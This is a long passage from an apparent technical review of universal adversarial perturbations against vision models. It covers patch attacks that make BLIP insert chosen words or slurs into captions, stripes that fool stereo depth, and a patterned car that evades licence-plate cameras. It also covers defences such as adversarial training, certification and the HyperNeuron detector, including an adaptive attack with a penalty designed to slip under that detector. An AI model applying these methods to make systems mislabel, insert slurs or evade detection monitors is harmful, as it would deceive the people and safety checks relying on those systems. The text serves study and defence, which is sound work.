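*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) extended the idea to BLIP, a Salesforce model that writes captions for pictures. BLIP divides a picture of 384 by 384 pixels into 576 tiles, each 16 pixels square. (The paper counts 577 because the model adds one input that isn't part of the picture.) BLIP then computes attention weights, which determine how much each tile influences the others.

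The attack runs the model on a batch of photographs, finds the tiles with the highest attention in each, and keeps the positions that come up most often. It then optimises the pixels in those tiles so that BLIP writes "a picture of a" followed by a word of the attacker's choice. The positions and the pixel changes are the same for every photograph. Parekh used 20 photographs to compute each pattern and 50 others to test it.

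With ordinary target words such as "cake" and "pillow", the attack succeeded in an average of 52% of tests with three tiles, 84% with five and 94% with seven, which cover about 1.2% of the picture. The averages for insults and racial slurs were 96% and 95%, including slang terms that a simple word filter might let through. However, the attack can insert a word without replacing the whole description. For example, one caption for the target "bottle" describes a person on a motorcycle with a bottle.

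The same pattern works across photographs, but it must be computed separately for each word and aligned with BLIP's tiles. Alignment is easy for someone who uploads a picture but very hard for someone using a sticker, because a slight camera movement can shift the sticker by a few pixels and push it across tile boundaries. All the tests were digital.

Parekh needed BLIP's weights, attacked no other model and ran all the tests alone. BLIP dates from 2022, and Parekh leaves open whether the attack would transfer to newer models. It might not transfer well, since Han and colleagues' images in the web-agent experiments mostly failed on models from other families. Parekh also kept the code and the finished patterns private, so anyone who wants to check the rates has to rebuild the attack from the description.

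### Stripes that confuse depth perception

Some patterns don't need much optimising. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle. The vehicle has two cameras side by side, and its software estimates distance by matching each point in the left picture with the same point in the right one. The horizontal shift between the two, called the disparity, is larger for nearer objects:

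distance = focal length × spacing between the cameras / disparity

Stereo cameras in self-driving cars are commonly 0.3 metres apart, according to *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025). With that spacing and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels. If the object carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a stripe in the left picture matches equally well at disparities of 20, 30 and 40 pixels, which correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres. The software may pick the wrong one.

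The Florida team, led by Sara Rampazzi and working with two universities in Japan, found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one experiment, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind it calculated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger automatic braking. The team tested the attack in simulation and with a real vehicle at the Florida university's test site. The ACM CCS security conference accepted the study for November 2026, but the announcement reports no success rate or independent replication.

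This attack is universal in an unusually strong sense because the pattern exploits the geometry of matching rather than the weights of one network. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

A simple pattern doesn't always work. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that repeating a texture over a whole picture misled depth software, but repeating it inside a small patch did little. In one test, a patch 7 metres away appeared to be at 7.1 metres. The patch worked only after the researchers optimised the spacing and texture of its stripes. The Florida team says that a well-placed small pattern can be enough, so the result probably depends on the pattern's size, its spacing and the software.

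### Do patches work on closed systems?

Few researchers have tested patches on products whose models they couldn't inspect, and the results are mixed. Brown and colleagues tried their printed toaster patch on Demitasse, an image-recognition app they hadn't used when computing the patch. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They thought printing might explain some of the weakness, since they hadn't accounted for which colours a printer can reproduce.

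Thys and colleagues' patch didn't transfer well even to Faster R-CNN, a public detector with a different design. The usual remedy is to compute a patch on several models at once. Brown and colleagues did this with four classifiers and tested the patch on a fifth, but all five were trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes.

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* found that patches optimised pixel by pixel transferred poorly among nine depth models. The team therefore searched for broad features, such as repeated blocks and sharp edges, that confuse many models. Xing and colleagues report that their optimised stripes also work on Intel's commercial RealSense cameras. This is some of the better evidence on closed systems. It concerns distance estimation, where the stripes exploit a weakness that many systems share.

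#### The patterned Toyota

The most publicised test of a closed system took place in August 2026. Bill Swearingen, a security professional, runs a project called noRecognition that generates patterns to confuse surveillance software. He and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of these patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock Safety, whose cameras read licence plates for police forces across the United States. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

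Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras, If You Turn Your Car Into A Blindfold* (2026) reports that the camera was over 90% confident that the plain car was a vehicle. Swearingen says that the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%, so the pattern had to lower the confidence below that. The camera still detected the car when its whole body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

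Swearingen had prepared by running about 31 million tests on 11 open-source detectors. These tests were digital, according to Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). He told the magazine that he could beat every model he had tried, but that a single pattern often failed on several different models. He was still looking for one that worked on many at once. The demonstration also doesn't show that the car's pattern would work on another car.

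Nobody outside the project and Donut Media has confirmed the result, and Swearingen has a commercial interest in it. He sells clothing and stickers with similar patterns through a crowdfunding campaign that had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* The programme notes warn that detecting a person and recognising a face are different problems, so a shirt that defeats person detection may do nothing against face recognition.

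The test also lacked the control that the study of aerial decals recommends. Carscoops describes no run in which the team wrapped the body and windows in plain vinyl. That might have hidden the Yaris just as well, because glass, wheels and body lines all help software recognise a car, and covering the windows removes some of these features whatever the covering looks like.

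## Can a model be trained to withstand universal perturbations?

Training can make a model much harder to fool with a universal perturbation, often with a loss of only a few percentage points of accuracy on clean images. Most of the attacks described so far targeted models trained on unaltered images. Adversarial training also trains the model on attacked images with their correct labels. It does not guarantee robustness, and the methods that provide a guarantee work only for small networks and very faint perturbations.

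### A contest between attacker and model

Adversarial training is a contest in which one side picks a perturbation δ to raise the loss and the other adjusts the weights w to lower it. For a universal perturbation, the goal is to

minimise over w: [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/N) · Σ l(w, xᵢ + δ) ]

In the usual version, which Mądry and colleagues established, the attacker picks a separate perturbation δᵢ for each image, so the maximum moves inside the sum:

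minimise over w: (1/N) · Σ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of l(w, xᵢ + δᵢ) ]

A universal attacker is weaker than one who can choose a perturbation for each input. Suppose that pattern A fools a model only on images 1 and 2, and pattern B fools it only on images 2 and 3. An attacker who can choose between them for each image fools the model on all three, but one who must use the same pattern on every image fools it on only two. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2019) proves that, under the same size limit, a universal attack can never cause a higher average loss than the best per-input attacks. This is because a per-input attacker can always use the universal perturbation on every image.

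They also found that a per-input perturbation can weaken what is already in the picture, such as the edges of a windowsill. A universal perturbation has to add strong patterns of its own, because it can't erase the edges of a picture the attacker hasn't seen. A model can therefore resist universal attacks by learning to ignore added patterns, even if it remains vulnerable to per-input attacks.

Training a model to withstand universal perturbations is difficult because it takes so much computation. Each perturbation takes a great many images to compute and starts to go out of date as soon as the model's weights change. On CIFAR-10, Pérolat and colleagues computed each perturbation in 20,000 steps of 100 images, or 2 million gradient computations. Each of their training steps used 256 images, so computing a new perturbation for every step would have multiplied the work by about 8,000.

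Three methods published between 2018 and 2021 avoid this drawback in different ways. They are no longer current, but later work still builds on them or uses them for comparison.

### 2018: keep every past perturbation

Pérolat and colleagues adapted fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. Their version works in rounds:

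1. Train the classifier for several thousand steps on the clean images and on copies carrying each stored perturbation.
2. Compute a new universal perturbation against the current classifier.
3. Store it, which takes no more memory than one image, and return to step 1.

The old perturbations matter in training because a model can lose its resistance to them. If it learns to ignore stripes and then trains only on dots, an attacker may be able to fool it with stripes again.

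The formula gives the most weight to clean images, and more to earlier perturbations than to later ones. In the third round, the clean images have 71% of the weight, the first perturbation 21% and the second 8%. The classifier therefore trains least on the newest perturbation, which best exploits its current weaknesses.

The team tested faint perturbations with ε = 16 on CIFAR-10, 8 on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 24 on ImageNet, and round patches with a diameter of 40% of the picture on CIFAR-100 and 50% on ImageNet. Each test used a new perturbation that the classifier hadn't trained on. The team published the accuracies as graphs, without exact numbers. On CIFAR-10, fictitious play gave slightly lower clean accuracy than normal training but much higher accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack with the faint perturbation almost matched clean accuracy.

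The main weakness is that the stored perturbations stay fixed while the classifier trains on them for thousands of steps. Mummadi and colleagues suspected that models learn to resist those patterns but remain vulnerable to new ones.

### 2019: share one perturbation across a group

Mummadi and colleagues computed perturbations during training, but each had to work on only a small group of images. With a batch of 128 images and groups of 64, they computed two perturbations, one for each group.

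1. Split the batch into two groups.
2. For each group, average the gradients of its 64 images and move one shared perturbation accordingly. Do this four times.
3. Add each perturbation to its own group and update the weights, using a mixture of the losses on clean and attacked images.

Computing one perturbation per group takes no longer than computing 128 separate perturbations, because every step still runs the same 128 images through the model. With a group of one image, this is ordinary adversarial training. As the group grows, the attack becomes weaker and closer to a true universal attack, although increasing the group size beyond 64 brought small gains.

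Mummadi and colleagues measured how large a universal perturbation had to be before the model made errors on 75% of images:

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | ε needed for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared | No loss | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, stronger setting | 90% | 44.1 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Normal | 77.57% | 8.4 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Shared | No loss | 15.0 |
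| 200 ImageNet classes | Shared, stronger setting | 72.74% | 25.6 |

Perturbations of 25 or 44 levels are easy to see, so the attacker no longer has the advantage of a faint mask. But the 75% error threshold is generous, since a model that was wrong on 60% of images would still count as withstanding the attack.

Ordinary adversarial training did surprisingly well on CIFAR-10. At the same clean accuracy, the perturbation needed to fool the model was only about 5 levels smaller than with Mummadi and colleagues' method. Ordinary adversarial training also beat fictitious play, whereas Pérolat and colleagues had found that it gave no protection at ε = 16. Tuning probably explains much of the disagreement, because Mummadi and colleagues tried nine perturbation sizes and four mixtures of clean and attacked images and compared the best results. A pass through the training data took 189 seconds with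 their method and 3,840 seconds with fictitious play.

Shared training protects less well against per-input attacks than ordinary adversarial training does. Another experiment used a model that labels every pixel of a street scene, and the attacker tried to make it output a completely different scene. After ordinary adversarial training, the attacker needed a universal perturbation of 62.5 levels or a per-input one of 11. After shared training, the attacker needed 111.7 levels for a universal perturbation but only 5.9 for a per-input one.

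### 2021: refine a stock of patches

Shafahi and colleagues had proposed universal adversarial training in 2018, a method that needs less computation. It keeps a single perturbation and improves it by one gradient step whenever the model's weights change. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, argued that a model easily learns to resist one such perturbation without becoming robust to others. They kept 1,000 patches, each with its own target class and step size to keep the patches different.

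1. For each training image, draw five patches from the stock, paste each at a random position and keep the one that causes the highest loss.
2. Refine that patch with five gradient steps against the current model.
3. Train the model on the image with the refined patch.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the refined one. A stored pixel of 100 and a refined pixel of 140, for example, give a new stored pixel of 110.

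The last step, a form of meta-learning, finds good starting points. A stored patch only needs to become a strong attack on the current model after five steps. The patches start as pieces cut from training images.

The team tested the method on Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are 64 pixels square, with patches of 24 by 24 pixels that cover 14% of the picture:

| Training | Clean | Attack starting from random noise | Attack starting from a piece of an image | Worst of four attacks |
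|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 55% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 57% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Shared adversarial | 58% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| Universal adversarial | 49% | 41% | 9% | 9% |
| Meta adversarial | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% |

Universal adversarial training looked fairly robust until the attacker started from a piece of an image, which reduced accuracy from 41% to 9%. Shared adversarial training works well against faint perturbations but hardly helped against patches of this size. Meta adversarial training held up against all four attacks and even improved clean accuracy. However, the evidence for its robustness is that these attacks failed, and Metzen and colleagues had just shown that a new attack could overturn such evidence. Meta adversarial training also reached only 23% accuracy under the worst attack when they started the stored patches from random noise.

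They also trained a YOLOv3 detector to find traffic lights and attacked it with patches covering 0.45% of the image. With normal training, the patch reduced the share of real lights detected from 47% to 37%. Average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that also penalises false alarms, fell much more sharply, from 0.41 to 0.09, because the detector reported traffic lights that weren't there. Under attack, the score was 0.26 with universal adversarial training and 0.38 with the best version of meta adversarial training.

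### Newer training methods

The strongest recent figures for faint perturbations come from Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They repair a finished model and don't need to compute any universal perturbations to do it. They treat the activity of the neurons in a layer as a probability distribution and compute its entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

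Entropy, H, is higher when neurons share activity more evenly. If four neurons share it equally, H is 1.39. If one has 97% of it and the others 1% each, H is 0.17. Sun and colleagues found that universal perturbations make the entropy in a network's deeper layers abnormally low, which suggests that a few features dominate the model's answer. To train a model to withstand these perturbations, they take clean images amounting to no more than 5% of the training data, alter each one within the size limit to lower the entropy, and train the model to label the altered images correctly.

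On average across seven networks, the repair reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 79.4% to 2.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 12.6% to 69.3%. The repair took 19 minutes on average and lowered clean accuracy by an average of two percentage points. For ResNet-50, an ImageNet model, the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 71.4% to 0.2%.

The targeted success rates make the method look somewhat more effective than it is. On another ImageNet model, VGG-19, targeted success fell to 7.7%, but accuracy under attack was only 43.1%, compared with about 66% on clean images. The perturbation rarely produced the attacker's chosen answer but still caused many errors, which are all an attacker needs to evade detection.

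*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes another approach, which computes perturbations class by class because a single universal one disturbs some classes too much. The method runs the attack and the training in parallel to save time, and reportedly defends better than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

A retrained model must also withstand perturbations recomputed against it. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) tested this with patches that hide objects from an infrared version of YOLOv3. Before any defence, the attack succeeded 86.21% of the time. Retraining the detector on five attacked images for every clean one cut the old patch's success rate to 28.16%. Optimising the patch again for the retrained detector raised the rate to 36.89%, so most of the reduction remained, although more than a third of attempts still succeeded.

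### Proving that one change cannot fool many images

All of these results depend on which attacks the researchers tried. A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation within a limit, including untried ones. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks designed for such proofs, defines certified accuracy as the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true accuracy under attack.

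Certificates normally cover one image at a time, which is too strict for a universal attacker. Suppose that the perturbation is a single number δ between −5 and 5. The model's margin is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score, so a positive margin means a correct answer. For two images, a verifier has established that

margin 1 ≥ 3 − δ
margin 2 ≥ 3 + δ

The verifier can't certify either image separately, because the first bound falls to −2 at δ = 5 and the second falls to −2 at δ = −5. But a universal attacker has to use the same δ for both images. The two bounds always add up to 6, so at least one is positive. The attacker can therefore fool the model on at most one image, and the certified accuracy is 50% instead of zero. The proof doesn't establish which image is safe, since that depends on δ.

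*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) distinguishes the claim that one perturbation fools most inputs from the claim that each input is fooled by some perturbation, which may differ between inputs. In the example, the second claim could be true of both images even though the first is provably false.

*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) turned this reasoning into the first general method for trained networks. The method encloses each nonlinear step between straight lines, which gives every margin a bound of the form a · δ + b. It then solves an optimisation problem to find the single δ that leaves the fewest images with positive bounds. The difficulty of this problem depends on the number of images and classes but not directly on the number of neurons.

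The improvement over separate proofs was modest. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, certified accuracy at ε = 8 rose from 40.67% to 52.00%. For an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, it rose from 28.67% to 33.00% at ε = 3. At the same values of ε, certified accuracy was zero with both methods for a larger network on each dataset.

A proof about 100 images doesn't automatically apply to the next one. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract an allowance t from the certified accuracy, where t solves

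(1 + 4t) · ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) · ln(1/ξ)

for n images and a permitted failure probability of ξ. At 90% confidence, t is about 11.5 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 for 1,000. For the digit network at ε = 6, they concluded from 1,000 images that no universal perturbation could push accuracy on new digits below 84.73%, with at least 90% confidence.

Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, got more out of the same idea. Zeng and colleagues drew the straight lines for each image separately, and only then looked for a shared δ. Banerjee and Singh adjust the lines for several images together, to make the combined bound as high as possible. If each margin has a bound aᵢ + Lᵢ · δ, and the weights λᵢ add up to 1, the combined bound is

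Σᵢ λᵢ · aᵢ − ε · Σⱼ | Σᵢ λᵢ · Lᵢⱼ |

where j runs over the input values. In the two-image example, both a's are 3 and the L's are −1 and +1. Equal weights cancel the second term and leave a bound of 3, which rules out a perturbation that fools the model on both images. The method raised certified accuracy by up to 16.5 percentage points on digits and 22 on CIFAR-10. But it doesn't scale to ImageNet models, and it can fail to find a proof even when the model is safe. The researchers suggested splitting hard cases into smaller ones, an approach that *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) pursues.

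### Training a model so that the proof works

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, tried to train models that would be easier to certify. Their method, CITRUS, computes a perturbation for each image in a batch, then applies to each image the perturbations made for the others. It draws a small box around each perturbed image and penalises the model if any point in the box might get the wrong label. It leaves out the image's own perturbation because a change that fools the model on only one image isn't universal.

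On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, leaving out each image's own perturbation raised clean accuracy from 50.24% to 63.12% and lowered certified accuracy only slightly, from 40.06% to 39.88%.

| Training (CIFAR-10, ε = 8) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 87.25% | 0.0% |
| Universal adversarial | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| Universal adversarial, by class | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| Best earlier certified training for single images | 52.38% | 41.57% |
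| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |

The near-zero figures mean that the verifier couldn't rule out an attack that fools those models on nearly every image, though such an attack may not exist. The test is also harsh, because it lets the attacker pick a new perturbation for every five images. Still, a developer who wants a certificate at this limit has to accept errors on more than a third of clean images. CITRUS does better at ε = 2, with 83.45% clean and 66.98% certified accuracy. Xu and Singh warn that a certificate against universal perturbations could give a false sense of security wherever per-input attacks are feasible.

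All these proofs concern faint changes to the whole picture. Proofs for patches use the limit on the patch's area instead.

### Would any of this help an ad-blocker?

Nobody appears to have tested these methods on a perceptual ad-blocker. Adversarial training would have an important advantage there, because all the extra work happens before release, so the model takes no longer to check a page.

Shared training might also force publishers to use a more visible mask. On CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, it roughly tripled the size of the perturbation an attacker needed, while lowering clean accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points. If the required perturbation also tripled for the imitation of Sentinel, a publisher would have to raise the mask's opacity from 1% to about 3%, increasing the largest possible change to a pixel value from 2.55 to 7.65. That could make some pages look slightly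 dirty, though publishers might put up with it.

False alarms are harder to prevent. The training would have to cover honeypots as well as hidden ads, or it might only teach the model to report more ads. The traffic-light experiment is the closest evidence that one training method can reduce both errors. However, the patches that attackers computed against the best-defended detector looked rather like traffic lights. A publisher could likewise build a honeypot that really looks like an ad. A model that classifies by appearance would correctly flag it, so no amount of training against perturbations would prevent the false alarm.

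Specialising an ad-blocker against universal masks could also help an ad network that uses per-input attacks, because shared adversarial training protected less against those attacks than ordinary adversarial training did.

Certificates are far from covering a page-based ad-blocker. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, while the screenshot fed to the imitation of Sentinel has 519,168. The proofs also deal with a single label per image, whereas the detector scores thousands of boxes.

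The timing favours the publisher too, because it can start computing a new mask as soon as a retrained ad-blocker comes out. Suppose a company releases a model every week and the publisher needs three hours to respond. If the new model resists only the old mask, the publisher's ads get through for 165 of the week's 168 hours, or 98% of the time. The company would have to keep recomputing masks itself and train against them, as meta adversarial training does with patches. The infrared experiment gives some hope that such resistance can last, but it covered only one round of recomputation, and an attack designed around the defence might regain more of its effectiveness.

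## Can a universal perturbation be detected as it arrives?

A detector can catch most universal perturbations as they arrive if the attacker hasn't planned for it. The main evidence comes from HyperNeuron, a detector that Co and colleagues tested on adversarial masks, patches and an ad-blocker. HyperNeuron adds a check to a finished model without retraining it. But it doesn't supply the right answer for an image it flags, so the software still needs a way to handle that image.

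Because a universal perturbation is a fixed pattern, a defender might keep a list of known patterns and search each picture for them, much as antivirus software searches for known code. But the attacker could then compute a new pattern. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* that many different universal perturbations exist and that they have little in common.

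In *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) proposed the first defence made specifically for these attacks. Their method uses a second network to try to clean every picture, and a separate detector examines what the cleaning removed. HyperNeuron doesn't need a second network because it uses numbers the model already computes.

### Strong signals in the hidden layers

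A convolutional network processes a picture in a series of hidden layers. Each layer produces many features, and each feature is a grid of numbers, called activations, that measure how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the picture.

A per-input attack only has to overcome the model's preference for the right answer on one picture. Suppose the score for the correct class beats the score for "brain coral" by between 1 and 8 points, depending on the picture. For a picture with a 1-point lead, the attacker needs to shift the scores by just over 1 point, but a universal perturbation that works on every picture has to shift them by more than 8. Co and colleagues reasoned that such a large shift must produce unusually strong activations in the hidden layers. In their photograph of a great white shark, both the mask and the patch clearly raised the average and the spread of the features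 the researchers examined.

Sun and colleagues' finding that a few neurons dominate a network's deeper layers under attack fits this idea, as does a result in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2020). On the images Borkar and colleagues used, the network VGG-16 was 69% accurate without a universal perturbation and 25% accurate with one. When they removed the perturbation's effect from the most susceptible half of a layer's features, the network regained at least 84% of its clean accuracy. Half is a large share of the features, so the damage was only moderately concentrated.

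### How HyperNeuron computes its score

The defender first chooses one layer to monitor and collects clean pictures to serve as a baseline. HyperNeuron then works as follows.

1. Reduce each feature's grid to a single number, either its average or its standard deviation, which measures how much the activations vary across the grid.
2. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that number over the clean pictures.
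3. For a new picture, convert each feature's number v to a z-score, (v − μ)/σ, which expresses how far the feature is from normal.
4. Average the highest z-scores, for example the top 10%.
5. Flag the picture if this average exceeds a threshold θ.

Here is an invented layer with four features, where the detector averages the top half of the z-scores:

| Feature | Clean mean μ | Clean spread σ | New picture v | z-score |
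|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2 |

The two highest z-scores are 4 and 2, so the picture's score is 3. With a threshold of 2.5, the detector flags it. Averaging all four z-scores would have given only 1.5, because the ordinary features would have lowered the average. Feature 4 has a higher z-score than feature 1, although it moved less, because it normally varies very little.

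To allow a false-alarm rate of 5%, the defender scores 1,000 clean pictures and sets the threshold θ so that 50 of the scores exceed it.

Choosing the layer does require some attacks. Co and colleagues computed perturbations to maximise the activations in each candidate layer, then picked the layer and statistic that best separated all these attacks from clean pictures. They acknowledge that HyperNeuron should do well against attacks of this kind, so its results on other attacks are more informative.

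### Masks and patches on ImageNet

Co and colleagues tested HyperNeuron on ResNet50, which has 16 blocks of layers. They computed the baseline from 50,000 training pictures, 50 for each ImageNet class, and tested the detector on 50,000 others. The results did not differ significantly when they repeated the evaluation with ten different baseline sets.

They counted any perturbed picture as an attack, even if the model still labelled it correctly. Their main measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked picture scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

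Masks were easiest to detect using the eighth block and the average of each feature. A mask with ε = 8, which had a universal evasion rate of 83.51%, was detected with an AUC of 0.95. Masks computed on other networks were also easy to detect. For the five targeted masks, the AUC ranged from 0.940 to 0.991.

For patches, the last block and the standard deviation worked best. Co and colleagues computed circular patches on 2,500 training pictures, targeting "jigsaw puzzle", "toaster" and "chocolate sauce". The AUC was above 0.9 for patches covering at least 8% of the picture and at least 0.8 for those covering 4%. They chose the block and statistic by testing the options on patches of the same kind, so these results may be slightly too high.

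They attribute the difference in layers to the features that the attacks exploit. A patch has to survive rotation and resizing, so it probably depends on the more complex features that form near the end of the network. They don't explain the difference in statistics, but simple arithmetic suggests a reason. In a grid of 16 activations that all equal 1, a mask that raises every activation to 2 doubles the average and leaves the standard deviation at zero. A patch that raises a single activation to 9 increases the average only to 1.5, but increases the standard deviation from zero to 1.94.

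Neither setting detects both attacks. Co and colleagues measured how often an attacked picture got a wrong label without triggering a warning, with each setting's threshold allowing 5% false alarms:

| | No detector | Mask setting | Patch setting | Both settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks: wrong and not flagged | 80.27% | 14.43% | 78.89% | 13.52% |
| Patches: wrong and not flagged | 88.65% | 86.63% | 11.37% | 11.06% |
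| Clean pictures: right and not flagged | 76.13% | 73.55% | 74.17% | 72.91% |

A defender who prepared only for masks would have had almost no protection from patches. Running both settings and flagging a picture if either exceeds its threshold solves this problem, but it also discards about 4% of the clean pictures that the model labels correctly.

#### Speed

HyperNeuron's best-known figure is a delay of 0.86 milliseconds per picture with both settings running. Co and colleagues processed 64 pictures at a time, and the detector raised the time per batch from 75.53 milliseconds to 130.82. The added 55.29 milliseconds is small in absolute terms, but it makes the whole process 73% slower. Software that handles one picture at a time can't spread the overhead over a batch, so its delay per picture would presumably be longer.

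SentiNet (unrelated to Adblock Plus's Sentinel) is an earlier detector that locates patches within a picture, and it takes about two seconds. It caught 98.5% of large toaster patches with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, while HyperNeuron caught 94.9% of similar patches with a false-alarm rate of 5.02%. The two tests used different networks, so the small difference in accuracy is less meaningful than HyperNeuron's large advantage in speed.

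#### Comparison with defences that must answer

Co and colleagues also compared HyperNeuron with two defences that try to label attacked pictures correctly. One was Borkar and colleagues' method, which repairs the most susceptible features in up to six layers. The other was a fast form of ordinary adversarial training with ε = 4.

| Defence | Masks that still succeed | Patches that still succeed | Clean accuracy |
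|---|---|---|---|
| Feature repair | 29.77% | 38.41% | 75.47% |
| Adversarial training | 48.72% | 78.88% | 53.83% |
| HyperNeuron, both settings | 13.52% | 11.06% | 72.91% |

The comparison favours HyperNeuron because it can reject an image instead of labelling it. A defence that perfectly restored ResNet50's normal behaviour would still leave the model's usual 23.87% error rate, and the comparison counts those errors as successful attacks. Feature repair gave the right label to about 70% of the pictures with masks. HyperNeuron discards most such pictures, which is fine for a website that screens uploads but much less useful for a car that has to keep driving. The comparison also omits adversarial training designed for universal perturbations, which usually lowers clean accuracy far less.

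### The ad-blocking test

For the second setting, Co and colleagues attacked the imitation of Sentinel that Tramèr and colleagues had released. It detected 80% of the ads in their 225 test screenshots. They computed new versions of the two page-wide masks, using limits of 0.3 to 8 levels on the change to each pixel value. The mask for hiding ads halved the number of detections when the limit was 1 level, and the mask for creating false detections doubled it when the limit was only 0.3.

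HyperNeuron separated attacked pages from clean ones almost perfectly. Using the average of each feature, it had an AUC above 0.99 at four layers of the network for both attacks, even when the perturbations were very faint.

This is the strongest published result for defending an ad-blocker against universal masks, but Co and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate for web pages, which a developer would need to know. A high AUC doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. If 1% of clean pages scored higher than every attacked page and the rest scored lower, the AUC would be 0.99, and a detector that caught every attack would raise false alarms on 1% of clean pages. A developer would also need to know how well HyperNeuron works in this setting against an attacker who knows about it, which they didn't test.

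The masks covered the whole page, which suits a detector that averages over it. A honeypot in the footer, or a perturbed strip below an ad, changes much less of the screenshot. If a strip covers 2% of the page and raises a feature by 10 there, the page-wide average rises by 0.2. The standard deviation might reveal such a strip, as it does a patch, but nobody has reported testing this.

### Does a wider reach make an attack easier to detect?

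Co and colleagues argue that a universal perturbation is easier to detect the more pictures it works on. If this holds, an attacker who wants to avoid HyperNeuron has to use a perturbation that works on fewer pictures, and so loses some of the advantage of a universal one.

On ImageNet, the masks that fooled the model most often were generally the easiest to detect, and those that often escaped detection fooled it on far fewer pictures. However, much of this pattern comes from comparing masks of different sizes. A larger mask fools the model more often and also disturbs the hidden layers more, so success and detectability would rise together even if fooling more pictures did not itself make a mask easier to detect. The pattern disappears among the five targeted masks, which all had the same size limit: "Jigsaw puzzle" had the highest success rate and the lowest detection AUC. Five masks are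 too few to disprove the trade-off, but they don't support it.

The argument about strong activations doesn't make the trade-off inevitable either. Small changes to many hidden features might add up to a large change in the output, as small changes to pixels do. Suppose a layer has 1,024 features, and raising any one of them by one standard deviation shifts the output by one unit. Raising ten features by 10 standard deviations each shifts the output by 100 units and produces enormous z-scores. Raising all of them by half a standard deviation shifts the output by 512 units, but increases each z-score by only 0.5. This ideal attack may be impossible because an attacker controls the pixels, not the features. Experiments are needed to determine how close an attacker can get.

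#### An attacker who knows about HyperNeuron

Co and colleagues tried an adaptive attack themselves. It looks for a mask δ that maximises

Σ [ L(xᵢ + δ) − ReLU( M(xᵢ + δ) − μ ) ]

where L is the model's loss, M is the average activation of each feature and μ is its clean mean. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the second term penalises features only when they rise above their clean mean.

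Against HyperNeuron's mask setting, the new mask's success rate averaged 53% of an ordinary mask's rate against an undefended model. If the ordinary mask succeeded 80% of the time without a detector, the new one would succeed about 42% of the time against the detector, roughly three times the rate ordinary masks achieved against it. The new mask was also significantly weaker against a model with no detector, as expected from the trade-off.

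A better attack could probably recover more, because this one doesn't target the number that HyperNeuron checks. In the four-feature example, it would penalise feature 1 by 0.5 and feature 4 by only 0.2, although feature 4 is the more suspicious of the two. It would also keep penalising features on pictures that were already below the threshold. An attacker who has read the code could use the penalty

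max( score − θ + κ, 0 )

which disappears once the score is safely below θ. Tramèr and colleagues used the same form of loss to push the ad-blocker's boxes below its threshold.

However, Co and colleagues tested the adaptive mask on the same 50,000 pictures they used to compute it. This favours the attacker, because the mask might do slightly worse on new pictures. The team didn't report an adaptive patch, or an attack on both settings at once.

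### Later detectors

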